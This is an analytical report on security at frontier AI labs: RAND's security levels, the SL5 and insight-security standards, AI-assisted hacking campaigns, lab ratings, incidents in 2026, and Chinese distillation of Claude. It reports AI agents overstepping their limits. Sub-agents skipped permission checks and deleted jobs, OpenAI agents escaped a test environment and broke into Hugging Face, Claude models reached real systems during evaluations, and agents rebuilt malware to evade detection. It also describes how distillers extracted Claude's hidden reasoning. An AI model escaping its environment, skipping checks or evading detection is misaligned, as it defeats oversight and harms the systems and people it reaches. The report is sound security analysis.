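RAND outlined SL5 as a set of measures that the industry had yet to develop. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to turn it into something a lab could build. It works with engineers from frontier labs, data-centre companies and government specialists, and it published a first draft of its standard in March 2026. The draft contains dozens of controls in ten families, from personnel security to supply chains. The task force wrote them as additions to the US government's general catalogue of security controls, which many high-security organisations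 already use.

Thiergart and colleagues began with facilities and hardware because these take longest to change. A lab can tighten its password rules in a day, but it cannot quickly add shielding against leaking radio signals to a finished data centre. The group wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to activate it within six months of deciding to. This is possible only if the buildings and equipment already exist.

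Chips are particularly hard to secure because labs don't design most of the ones they use. Security features can take years to develop, so a lab has to persuade its suppliers early on to build them. Thiergart and colleagues found that the memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips relies on the host computer's processor, whereas an SL5 system would need the AI chip to protect itself. Commercial chip-makers also generally don't consider physical attacks.

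In the proposed design, a lab would develop its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. The weights would be kept in "weight enclaves" inside that network, each in a single building. Only code that the lab had tested and signed could run in an enclave, and programmers could not experiment there directly. Anything too large for the traffic cap would have to travel between enclaves on encrypted physical media. Two authorised people would have to be in the protected areas at all times.

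This could make it very hard to train one model across several data centres, because the machines constantly exchange large amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues left open whether a long-distance link could ever be safe enough. They were also unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably screen training data for hidden attacks. Security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the work, but according to the acknowledgements, contributors do not necessarily endorse it.

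In considering an isolated network, the group mainly had in mind a lab close to automating its own AI research. Such a lab might earn more from using a model internally than from selling access to it, and so lose less by cutting the model off from the internet. For models that do serve customers, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities with one-way data links, fixed software and limited connectivity.

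### Protecting ideas

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the RAND scale from model weights to the know-how behind them. It keeps the five attacker grades and defines five matching insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. It also lists 44 methods of attack, drawing on a workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 specialists.

Better algorithms are valuable because they reduce the computing power needed to build a model. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing power that language models needed to reach a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a thief who stole two years' worth of ideas could build an equally good model with an eighth of the computing power.

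Even the most valuable ideas can be easy to steal. Workshop participants pointed out that the central idea of the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

Ideas are also stored in many places. A training method may exist in code, chat messages, slides for executives and the memories of everyone who worked on it, and each needs a different kind of protection. Outsiders can work out some methods by studying a model's answers and how quickly it produces them.

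Six of the 44 methods are new to this framework, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing out secrets in conversation, and learning from former employees. The specialists thought even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as wrong settings and careless former staff, because exploiting them depends more on the lab's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

As the main defence, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommended dividing knowledge into compartments so that no single person can give away everything. At ISL2 this means sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it. By ISL4 each compartment has its own encryption, and at ISL5 nobody who works in one of the top compartments may work in another. These divisions go against the way AI researchers work, since they often make progress by combining ideas from different areas.

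The higher levels would also restrict employees' private lives. ISL4 includes strict rules on foreign travel and requires employees to report relationships. ISL5 bans remote work on protected ideas and may include on-site living quarters. Specialists from conventional cybersecurity doubted that the soundproofing and electronic shielding at these levels were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence agencies considered them essential for defending against states.

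A lab may reasonably choose different levels for its weights and its insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues gave the example of a company at level four for weights and level two for insights. A report that a lab is "at level three" means little unless it specifies what the lab protects at that level.

### When AI does part of the hacking

RAND's grades measure attackers in people, weeks and dollars, but AI can now do some of those people's work. In November 2025 Anthropic described a campaign that a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group had run largely with Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), this method had spread by September 2026 to every class of attacker the company investigated, including lone individuals.

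One of Anthropic's cases involves a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. Defenders could previously slow such a group by detecting its tools and forcing it to write new ones. In a separate criminal case, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

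An attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026 also fits poorly into RAND's table, because it took about as long as RAND allows an amateur but achieved more than would be expected of one. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) recounts the findings of the Israeli security firm Dream, which called the attack nearly autonomous. Over four days, up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems and compromised at least 85 accounts.

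These cases are not a representative sample, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones it had found and can detect misuse of its own models far better than misuse of anyone else's. They show what some attackers can do with AI, but not how common such attacks are.

Anthropic and US intelligence agencies tested the company's Mythos model together, and it found certain flaws in classified government systems within hours, according to an unnamed US official cited in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026). This does not mean that Mythos could have exploited the flaws in that time. Senator Mark Warner made a stronger claim than this account supports when he said at a Senate hearing in June 2026 that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, the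 head of the NSA.

More than 100 security specialists also told the government that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting software flaws but "not uniquely good", the Associated Press reported. They were protesting an order that barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, not responding to Warner. If they were right, labs have more reason to worry, because attackers could get similar help from other models, including open-source ones that no company can withdraw.

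RAND's grades can still measure an attacker's strength despite these changes, because RAND defined each grade as covering operations "comparable to" those of a team of a certain size. One person whose AI agents do the work of ten experienced hackers can therefore count as OC3.

The grades are becoming a less useful guide to who can attack and how often. A lab that once felt safe at SL2 because no crime syndicate was interested in it may now face individuals with a syndicate's abilities. States can also attempt more attacks. Lee cited a Taiwanese security firm's finding that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their volume of attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models for some of the work.

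AI gives attackers much less of what separates OC4 and OC5 from the lower grades. It cannot give criminals legal protection, access to a national phone network or an agent who has spent years inside a company. Defenders can also use the same models to find and fix flaws first. So AI has probably narrowed the gap between individuals and syndicates more than the gap between syndicates and the strongest states.

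### Expert opinion without an audit

RAND warned that its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. It provided no audit procedure and said that deciding whether a real system meets a level is difficult and even controversial. Two competent reviewers could grade the same lab differently, especially near the boundary between levels.

In a separate study of industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, RAND found that a working compliance regime needs capable institutions, security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. The security levels are at best a draft of those security requirements.

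Nobody has shown from experience that the levels work as intended. That would take a record of how systems at each level fared against attackers of each grade, and attackers and defenders keep most of that information secret. A lab can hire skilled people to test its defences, and RAND expects it to from SL2 upwards. But a lab cannot rehearse an OC5 attack, because no private testing team has a billion dollars, a thousand specialists and decades of secret access.

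The estimates also go out of date quickly. In 2024, RAND's specialists estimated that an ordinary state operation had only a 20–40% chance of succeeding with distillation. Two years later, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of using it against American labs on a large scale. The comparison is inexact, because a company may be satisfied with a partial copy. The researchers had marked distillation and six other methods as likely to change very rapidly, but not the discovery of zero-days, which Mythos has since drawn the most attention for.

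## How well are the leading labs protected today?

OpenAI and Anthropic can probably keep out most criminals but not a determined state. Anthropic has conceded much the same about itself. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that outside security reviews had put both companies at or just below SL3, the RAND security level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders. The newspaper cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report.

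Press accounts leave some doubt about who did the assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) mentions RAND only as the author of the standards. But according to Faisal, Anthropic said that RAND did the assessments, and objected that RAND did them without access to the company's internal systems.

Reviewers' lack of access makes the ratings less certain, but not necessarily too low. It is reasonable to object that reviewers can't give labs credit for the many defences they keep secret, but reviewers also can't see weaknesses such as a forgotten copy of the weights or a badly configured server.

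Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House National Security Council and has examined security at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the Financial Times that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and well short of what they would need against China. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that she wants them to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. These measures could slow the development of new models. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, saw a mismatch between the dangers the labs describe and what they spend on security. She said they should "frankly be required to do a lot more".

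### Anthropic's own assessment

Anthropic sorts its models into safety tiers and puts the most capable in ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). The name resembles RAND's SL3, but the two standards are separate. ASL-3 is meant to protect model weights against "most attackers", and in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, the company spelled out which ones. The protections cover criminal gangs, hacktivists, companies that spy on rivals, and unsophisticated insiders. They do not cover:

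- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with new attack techniques or through a compromised insider
- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from zero-days
- sophisticated insiders, meaning those who have continuing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access

The last exclusion may help explain the reviewers' rating. SL3 covers insider threats, so a lab that does not claim to stop insiders with access to these systems arguably falls short of SL3 by its own account.

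Anthropic kept the same limits in its next risk report, in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, reports the company's statement that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, could yet meet the bar for stopping such states and insiders. Anthropic had little to gain by admitting its own shortcomings, so that part of the statement is credible. The part about its rivals is weaker evidence, because Anthropic presumably cannot inspect their systems and its own shortcomings look more normal if rivals share them.

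Both reports list the same ten controls:

| Control | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing bandwidth | Slow down the copying of weights and make it easier to notice |
| Two-person approval | Stop one employee or one stolen account from opening access to weights |
| Approved software only | Block malware on employees' devices, however it arrives |
| Hardware security keys | Defeat fake login pages |
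| Approved devices only | Keep unknown computers out of systems that hold weights |
| Cloud storage restrictions | Prevent anyone from saving weights outside the protected area |
| Hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts | Shorten the useful life of stolen credentials |
| Network segmentation | Stop an intruder from moving from a less sensitive system to a more sensitive one |
| Central monitoring | Detect unusual activity across the company |
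| Approved network locations only | Make stolen credentials useless from the attacker's own machines |

An outsider cannot tell from this list how strong the controls are. In February Anthropic gave no figure for its bandwidth limit, which determines whether a thief would need a few hours or a year to steal the weights. In August it blacked out caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which six, so a reader cannot know whether a given control protects every copy of the weights or only most of them. Anthropic has a good reason for secrecy, since attackers can read the reports too.

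Anthropic had already admitted in April to making errors in its security processes while developing Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos, and called that standard insufficient for more capable models. The August report described another lapse, in which an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started sub-agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. Automated monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the sub-agents, and Anthropic found out only because the jobs had disappeared.

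That monitoring looks for misbehaving AI, and Anthropic has separate systems for detecting human intruders. Still, if a spy had taken control of such an agent and quietly copied files, there would have been no missing jobs to reveal it. Anthropic has since added controls that it believes would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

Anthropic expects model weights to become harder to protect. It keeps adding computing capacity from several providers, some with less mature security than others. It also expects AI models, and so attackers, to improve faster than its defences. Finally, theft becomes more attractive as the company closes off easier ways to get at a model's abilities, for example by checking customers more carefully and making distillation harder.

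The easier routes are not closed yet. Anthropic described its latest defences against distillation as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them. But attackers can't distill a model through a public interface if the lab keeps it internal. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported on such a model, which Anthropic described as one of many exploratory versions it does not intend to release.

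Anthropic revised its public safety roadmap on 19 October 2026. By 1 January 2027 it aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by employees, intruders or the models themselves. By 1 July 2027 it aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements to protect its systems from theft and tampering. In October it added goals for the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platforms, because it is building more of its own data centres.

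In the same roadmap, Anthropic called it plausible that its systems could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, in fields including weapons development and AI. Its models could therefore become much more valuable to a thief several months before the deadline for its main security work. Anthropic says it expects to have met most of its goals by then.

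### Has Anthropic narrowed its promises?

Anthropic's safety tiers come from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules that ties stronger protections to more capable models. Earlier editions defined the ASL-3 tier by broad goals and specific lists of required controls. Anthropic's first report on implementing ASL-3 had separate sections on access controls, monitoring, resourcing and audits. By February 2026 the company had dropped the lists as "overly rigid", though it kept the tiers and the broad goals.

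In the roadmap, Anthropic promises to keep its protections at least as rigorous as they are today, but adds that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

Zvi, a writer who follows the labs closely, argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that such promises are losing their force. The original idea was for a company to commit in advance to taking a certain step if a model crossed a certain line. Zvi now expects Anthropic or any other frontier lab to move the line, or find some other way to ignore it, when a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless. This criticism concerns the thresholds for dangerous abilities more than the protection of weights, but it applies to both. Even an outsider with access, who could check whether a company has adopted a required control, could not easily check whether it is "highly protected" against "most attackers".

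The insider exclusion is also open to interpretation. Anthropic defined sophisticated insiders by their access, not their employer, and customers can use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. Read broadly, the exclusion covers people at those companies who can reach the systems that run the model. On a narrower reading, the protections should still stop a technician who can touch the machines but has no authorised access to the weights. The two readings could differ by hundreds of people.

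Anthropic replies that the distinction between its tiers remains stable and that ASL-3 models still get substantially greater protection. It has also said it will try not to weaken a roadmap goal just because it cannot meet it, and it publishes a log of changes. In May, for example, it moved the deadline for a trial of isolated research networks from mid-month to the end of September, saying it wanted the staff involved to do more urgent security work.

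Zvi accepts part of this case, agreeing that a company would never write a strict rule if it could never relax it. He also credits Anthropic with voluntarily disclosing alarming mistakes.

Dropping a list of required controls does not prove that security got worse, and a company can satisfy a fixed list while attackers change methods. But a flexible standard requires outsiders to trust the company more, unless someone independent can check its security. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report but did not. Anthropic has since committed to giving embedded independent evaluators deeper access to its models and internal information. If their work extends to security, it could address the company's own complaint about RAND.

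### Other American labs and their Chinese competitors

Less evidence is available for the other labs. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared companies' published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that 11 of them covered the security of model weights. The comparison included policies from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These policies are statements of intent, and they can differ a great deal. xAI's, for example, relies heavily on benchmark scores to assess its models. Those scores may help show when a model needs protection, but not whether the protection works.

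The ratings reported in December did not cover Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. An online analysis, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, put frontier AI companies as a group at roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, but individual companies may differ widely. A policy and a group rating are not enough to place any of these three companies on the scale.

The same is true of Chinese labs. Some of their models, such as Z.AI's GLM 5.3, need no protection from theft because anyone can download the weights. But a Chinese lab may still have unreleased models, research secrets and training systems that a foreign service would like to steal or sabotage. Without comparable reviews, the December ratings can't show whether American labs are better or worse protected than Chinese ones.

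### Break-ins and escapes in 2026

Incidents provide evidence about real systems rather than written commitments. In September 2026 CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) described how researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI with the help of Claude. Rao (2026) points out in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that they did this as part of a bug-hunting programme, which companies run so that friendly hackers will find flaws before hostile ones do.

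If three bug hunters could get in, a state's hackers probably could too, since RAND assumes that an ordinary state operation has 100 people. That does not mean that either group could reach the weights, which a lab should keep behind further barriers. A state would also have to avoid detection while it looked for the weights and copied out a very large file, whereas bug hunters can stop once they have proved that a flaw exists.

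In the spring, outsiders got access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most sensitive models, without needing its weights. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, a credential for sending queries to Anthropic's models. The key worked for several models and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it in April, and reported that nobody had reached model weights or customer data.

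The fast response is encouraging, but it began only after a model with strong hacking abilities had been exposed for two weeks. In that time, a foreign intelligence service with the same key could have used the model to search for zero-days or collected its answers for distillation, though the key would not have let it download the model.

The incident also points to a risk of infiltration through contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that about 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, vetted them. A state would need only one willing or planted worker among them to gain a foothold, and that person would face less scrutiny than a job applicant at the lab. However, most such workers would be far from having access to the model weights.

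In July 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers. Zvi wrote that the failures behind the breach had also unintentionally corrupted part of OpenAI's training process. In August, more than 100 technology and financial companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter calling for urgent work on defences against AI-enabled hacking, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* (2026).

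The breach means that a boundary OpenAI was relying on had failed. It is not evidence that anyone obtained OpenAI's weights, because an AI agent can attack another company over the internet while its weights stay on the developer's servers. A path that lets an agent out of a test environment might also let stolen data out or an intruder in, although a lab may guard its stored weights much more carefully than its test environments.

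Anthropic then found similar failures of its own in a review of 141,006 test runs, which Zvi says it began only because of the events at OpenAI. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment run by another organisation allowed it.

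That delay is relevant to theft because Anthropic had records of the intrusions but did not notice them until it went looking, and a careful human intruder would try to leave fewer records. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office complained that Anthropic had not fully answered questions about the incidents, including which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach. The answer would help show whether an attacker who took over a model in a test could get closer to the weights.

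## What would a state gain by stealing a model rather than copying it or waiting?

Chinese companies already publish models only months behind the best American ones, and distillation lets a company copy some of a rival's abilities without breaking in. A state that stole a model would therefore mainly gain time, perhaps a month or two for a model already on sale and much longer for one its developer has kept to itself.

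### What the weights give a thief

A state that runs its own copy of a model can use it without anyone else refusing or recording its requests. People who use a model over the internet may not know who receives theirs. In September 2026 Anthropic described a user, probably linked to the Chinese army, who was analysing surveillance footage of one person with what appeared to be Moonshot's Kimi model. Moonshot was secretly passing the requests to Claude, so an American company received them.

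A thief can also train the model further, to weaken its refusals or improve it at a particular job. With the weights, the thief can also see the probability the model gives to every possible next word and any reasoning the developer hides from customers. Both are better training material for another model than the finished answers, so a thief could distill the model far more effectively than a customer could.

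The weights would also help an attacker look for weaknesses in the original model. Through the public interface, an attacker has to rely on trial and error. One Chinese lab sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting its hidden reasoning. Most failed, and every one gave Anthropic a chance to notice. Someone with the weights could run millions of such tests unobserved and calculate which changes to a prompt most weaken the model's refusals. A trick that worked on the copy would probably work on the original until the developer retrained it.

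A state that stole a model would still need chips to run it, but not many for a single copy. A model with a trillion one-byte parameters takes up a terabyte of memory, about as much as 13 of the H800 chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market have, so two eight-chip servers would be enough. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* put DeepSeek's cluster at 50,000 H800s, which could hold about 3,000 copies of a model that size. The supply of chips would therefore barely limit an intelligence service with a few difficult questions, but it would limit a country that wanted to use the model throughout its economy.

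A state that steals a model's weights still has to get the model running on unfamiliar equipment. Building a successor is harder because the weights don't include the training methods, and the stolen model becomes outdated as the lab develops the next one. A model that is good at research could make up for some of the missing know-how. Anthropic's staff, for example, use an unreleased model known as Model 2 to write software and automate engineering, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026).

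A state can get much of this without theft, however. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it in private and retrain it, and some of these models have few safeguards to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, also found that the model's safeguards let it help develop software exploits. A state that only wants a private model without strict rules can download one for free. A state would steal an American model to learn that model's particular weaknesses, or to get the last few months of progress.

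### How much time a theft saves

The time gained can be written as

G = L − A − D

where L is how long after a model's release the thief could expect to get an equal one anyway, A is the model's age since release when the thief takes it, and D is the extra time needed to get the stolen copy working. If G is zero or less, the thief might as well have waited. For a model that the developer has not yet released, A is negative and so adds to the gain.

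Published comparisons of open and closed models give a rough value for L. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) matched each major open-weight release to the first public closed model with the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at the level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

A thief who stole Fable 5.1 on its release day would have had 64 days before Moonshot published the weights of an equally capable model on 4 November. The other 29 days of the gap came after that, when anyone could download Moonshot's model. If getting the stolen copy working took a month, the thief would have been ahead for about five weeks.

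The gap between open-weight and frontier models is wider in hacking. *Open-weight models*, a collection of studies by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the hacking gap at six to seven months in October 2026, with Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Earlier that year, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

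The table applies the formula to these gaps. It assumes a month to get the copy working and, in the last two rows, a theft four months before release:

| Stolen model and its use | L (months) | A (months) | D (months) | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model, on release day, for general work | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 months |
| Public model, two months after release, for general work | 3 | 2 | 1 | None |
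| Public model, on release day, for hacking | 6–7 | 0 | 1 | 5–6 months |
| Unreleased model, for general work | 3 | −4 | 1 | 6 months |
| Unreleased model, for hacking | 6–7 | −4 | 1 | 9–10 months |

The gap for practical work may be longer than three months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public data but eight to ten months behind on those with private data. Developers can tune a model to a test they have seen, even without meaning to. But a government may have access to models that its domestic companies have not published, which would shorten its wait.

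A few months can matter a lot in hacking, because zero-days lose their value when defenders fix them. But if the thief steals a public model, defenders can use the same model to find the same flaws. The five or six months in the table are therefore a lead over other models with weak safeguards, not over defenders. Older models are also good enough for some attacks. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

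An unreleased model could give the thief a lead over the defenders as well. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Model 2 was more capable than its Mythos 5, though SC Media reported that the improvement was smaller than the leap to Mythos Preview. The thief's head start from such a model is the time public models take to match it, plus the time open-weight models then take to match the public ones. Outsiders cannot measure this head start because, as Raschka noted, labs may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models.

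Distillation requires access to a model, so a state that wants one the general public cannot use, such as Anthropic's Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, has to steal it, find someone with access, or wait. The distillation campaigns Anthropic described in September targeted its generally available models, and the company had seen no attempts against either Mythos model.

### How a distillation campaign works

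Most of the public detail on how these campaigns work comes from Anthropic, which accused seven Chinese labs in September 2026. The company does not offer Claude in China, so the labs reached it through proxy services called "transfer stations". These services open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, or use access keys stolen from legitimate customers.

The labs then need a large supply of good questions, and some took them from their own users. Xiaomi saved users' conversations with its models and replayed them to Claude. Moonshot passed some customers' requests straight to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek did much the same with selected users of outside coding tools.

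The labs most wanted the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A student model can learn how to solve a problem by training on this reasoning, whereas the answer alone shows only the result. Anthropic therefore withholds Claude's full reasoning and returns a coded reference to it. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text. Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning before answering by adding an instruction to every request.

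Finally, the labs cleaned the transcripts and used them as training examples. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had Claude do much of the cleaning. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, so it could distill Claude partly from conversations that other people had paid for. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a proxy service that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic inferred that the service was meant to collect training data.

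Anthropic published volumes for five of the seven:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | More than 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.AI | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
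| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The daily averages are calculations, and those for Alibaba and Moonshot assume activity throughout the three months. DeepSeek's total is smaller than Moonshot's, but it covers a much shorter period.

The five totals add up to about 190 million exchanges, compared with the 16 million that Anthropic reported in February. Some of the increase may reflect better detection. When Anthropic first accused Alibaba of a record campaign, it counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. The totals also include more than copied answers, since Z.AI used most of its traffic to clean transcripts it already had.

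Distillation can transfer a good deal of a model's ability. Anthropic listed reasoning, coding and the use of software tools among the labs' targets. In Anthropic's experiments, a distilled model became more capable in biology and hacking even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about either. The company didn't publish these experiments in enough detail for outsiders to check them, and it has an interest in making distillation look dangerous.

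When a model is copied by training another on its answers, its safeguards mostly don't carry over, because a copier who selects useful answers has no reason to include the refusals. Anthropic's February disclosure, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, warned that models built this way were unlikely to retain the safeguards.

A distilled model also falls short of the original. In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic wrote that distillation could bring Chinese labs to within a few months of the American frontier but could not give China equal or superior abilities.

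### Espionage, breach of contract or competition?

The US government has treated distillation as a national-security problem since April 2026. A White House memo that month accused foreign entities of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and tricking models into revealing proprietary information, as ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* reported. The State Department then told its diplomats to raise the issue with other governments, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*.

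The NSA, CISA and the FBI followed in September with a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. Anthropic's list omits StepFun and adds Xiaomi and SenseTime.

The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but object that the six companies got round geographic restrictions and broke the American companies' terms of use to make their own models quicker and cheaper to develop. The conduct in the two accounts ranges from breach of contract to fraud:

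- Training a competing model on answers from a paid service, against its terms, is a breach of contract.
- Opening accounts with stolen cards and keys is fraud, and it also harms the people they belong to.
- Extracting reasoning that a developer has deliberately hidden is closer to taking a trade secret.
- Sending customers' documents to a rival without telling them is a wrong against the customers.

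None of this is ordinary competition, but it is state espionage only if a government is behind it. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* pointed out that artists, authors and media organisations are suing American labs for training on copyrighted work without permission. This doesn't excuse stolen credit cards, but it weakens any general claim by the labs that nobody may train a model on someone else's output.

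Some American analysts think the legal category matters less than where the abilities end up. Just Security argued that the government has an interest in keeping distilled abilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems, regardless of any harm to American companies. In written testimony to a House committee, Mahmood described distillation as a step in an escalation of methods that leads to substantial support from China's security services. This forecast does not show that the security services were involved in the campaigns so far.

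The Chinese government rejects the accusations. Its embassy in Washington called the White House's claims "pure slander", as Lawfare reported, and said Beijing attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property. After the September advisory, an embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory. Alibaba also did not immediately respond to Anthropic's accusations, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

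A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai interpreted the American campaign as a sign of deeper unease about China's progress, especially in open-source models. Such unease may well be part of the motive, but neither that interpretation nor the embassy's general denials address the specific claims about accounts, dates and methods.

In the advisory, the agencies recommended that labs subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, so that the copied material is worth less. The Next Web objected that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. Labs already face a similar problem with checks against misuse. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a Senate committee that stricter checks make a product harder for everyone to use.

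### Does the evidence lead to the Chinese state?

The three agencies said only that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. CyberScoop summarised this position as tacit encouragement without direction. The agencies' caution is significant because they have access to secret intelligence and had good reason to name a government sponsor if they could. Anthropic went further in its July statement, calling the distillers' operations "backed by an authoritarian state", but the statement gave no evidence of orders, funding or help from officials.

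Some of Anthropic's own findings suggest that the Chinese state was not closely supervising the work. The footage Moonshot passed to Claude came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside Chinese military facilities. Moonshot also exposed live credentials from several major Chinese companies, and DeepSeek relayed requests from engineers building a police case-management system. An intelligence service in charge of these campaigns would hardly have let such material go to an American company.

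The state may still benefit, because Chinese military and police users already work with these companies' models and can get improvements from distillation without any special arrangement. On the public evidence, though, the campaigns are commercial operations that the government probably knows about and tolerates.

### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development. They also called DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But the figure was never a full account of what DeepSeek spent. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center estimated that 10,000 of DeepSeek's older Nvidia chips alone would have cost close to $80 million. DeepSeek had several advantages, including cheap copied data and a large stock of chips.

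The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek later updated both of its models, which might explain why the list includes the newer American ones, but that explanation does not fit the period the agencies gave. Anthropic's logs independently support much of the advisory, but the error is a reason not to rely on it for how much any one Chinese model depended on distilling an American one.

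The size of the gap offers only indirect evidence. Epoch AI estimated that open models were about three months behind in October 2025 and four months behind on average in early 2026. Raschka's December estimate was again about three months. Reported distillation grew more than tenfold during 2026, but the gap did not clearly narrow. That could mean the extra copying added little, or that Chinese labs needed it just to keep pace with faster American progress.

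Chips and money probably matter at least as much. Lawfare cited a long delay to DeepSeek's V4 model as evidence that American export restrictions were already slowing Chinese labs, and called those restrictions the most effective tool available. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argued that the future of open models depends more on economics than on ability, because labs need revenue to keep investing.

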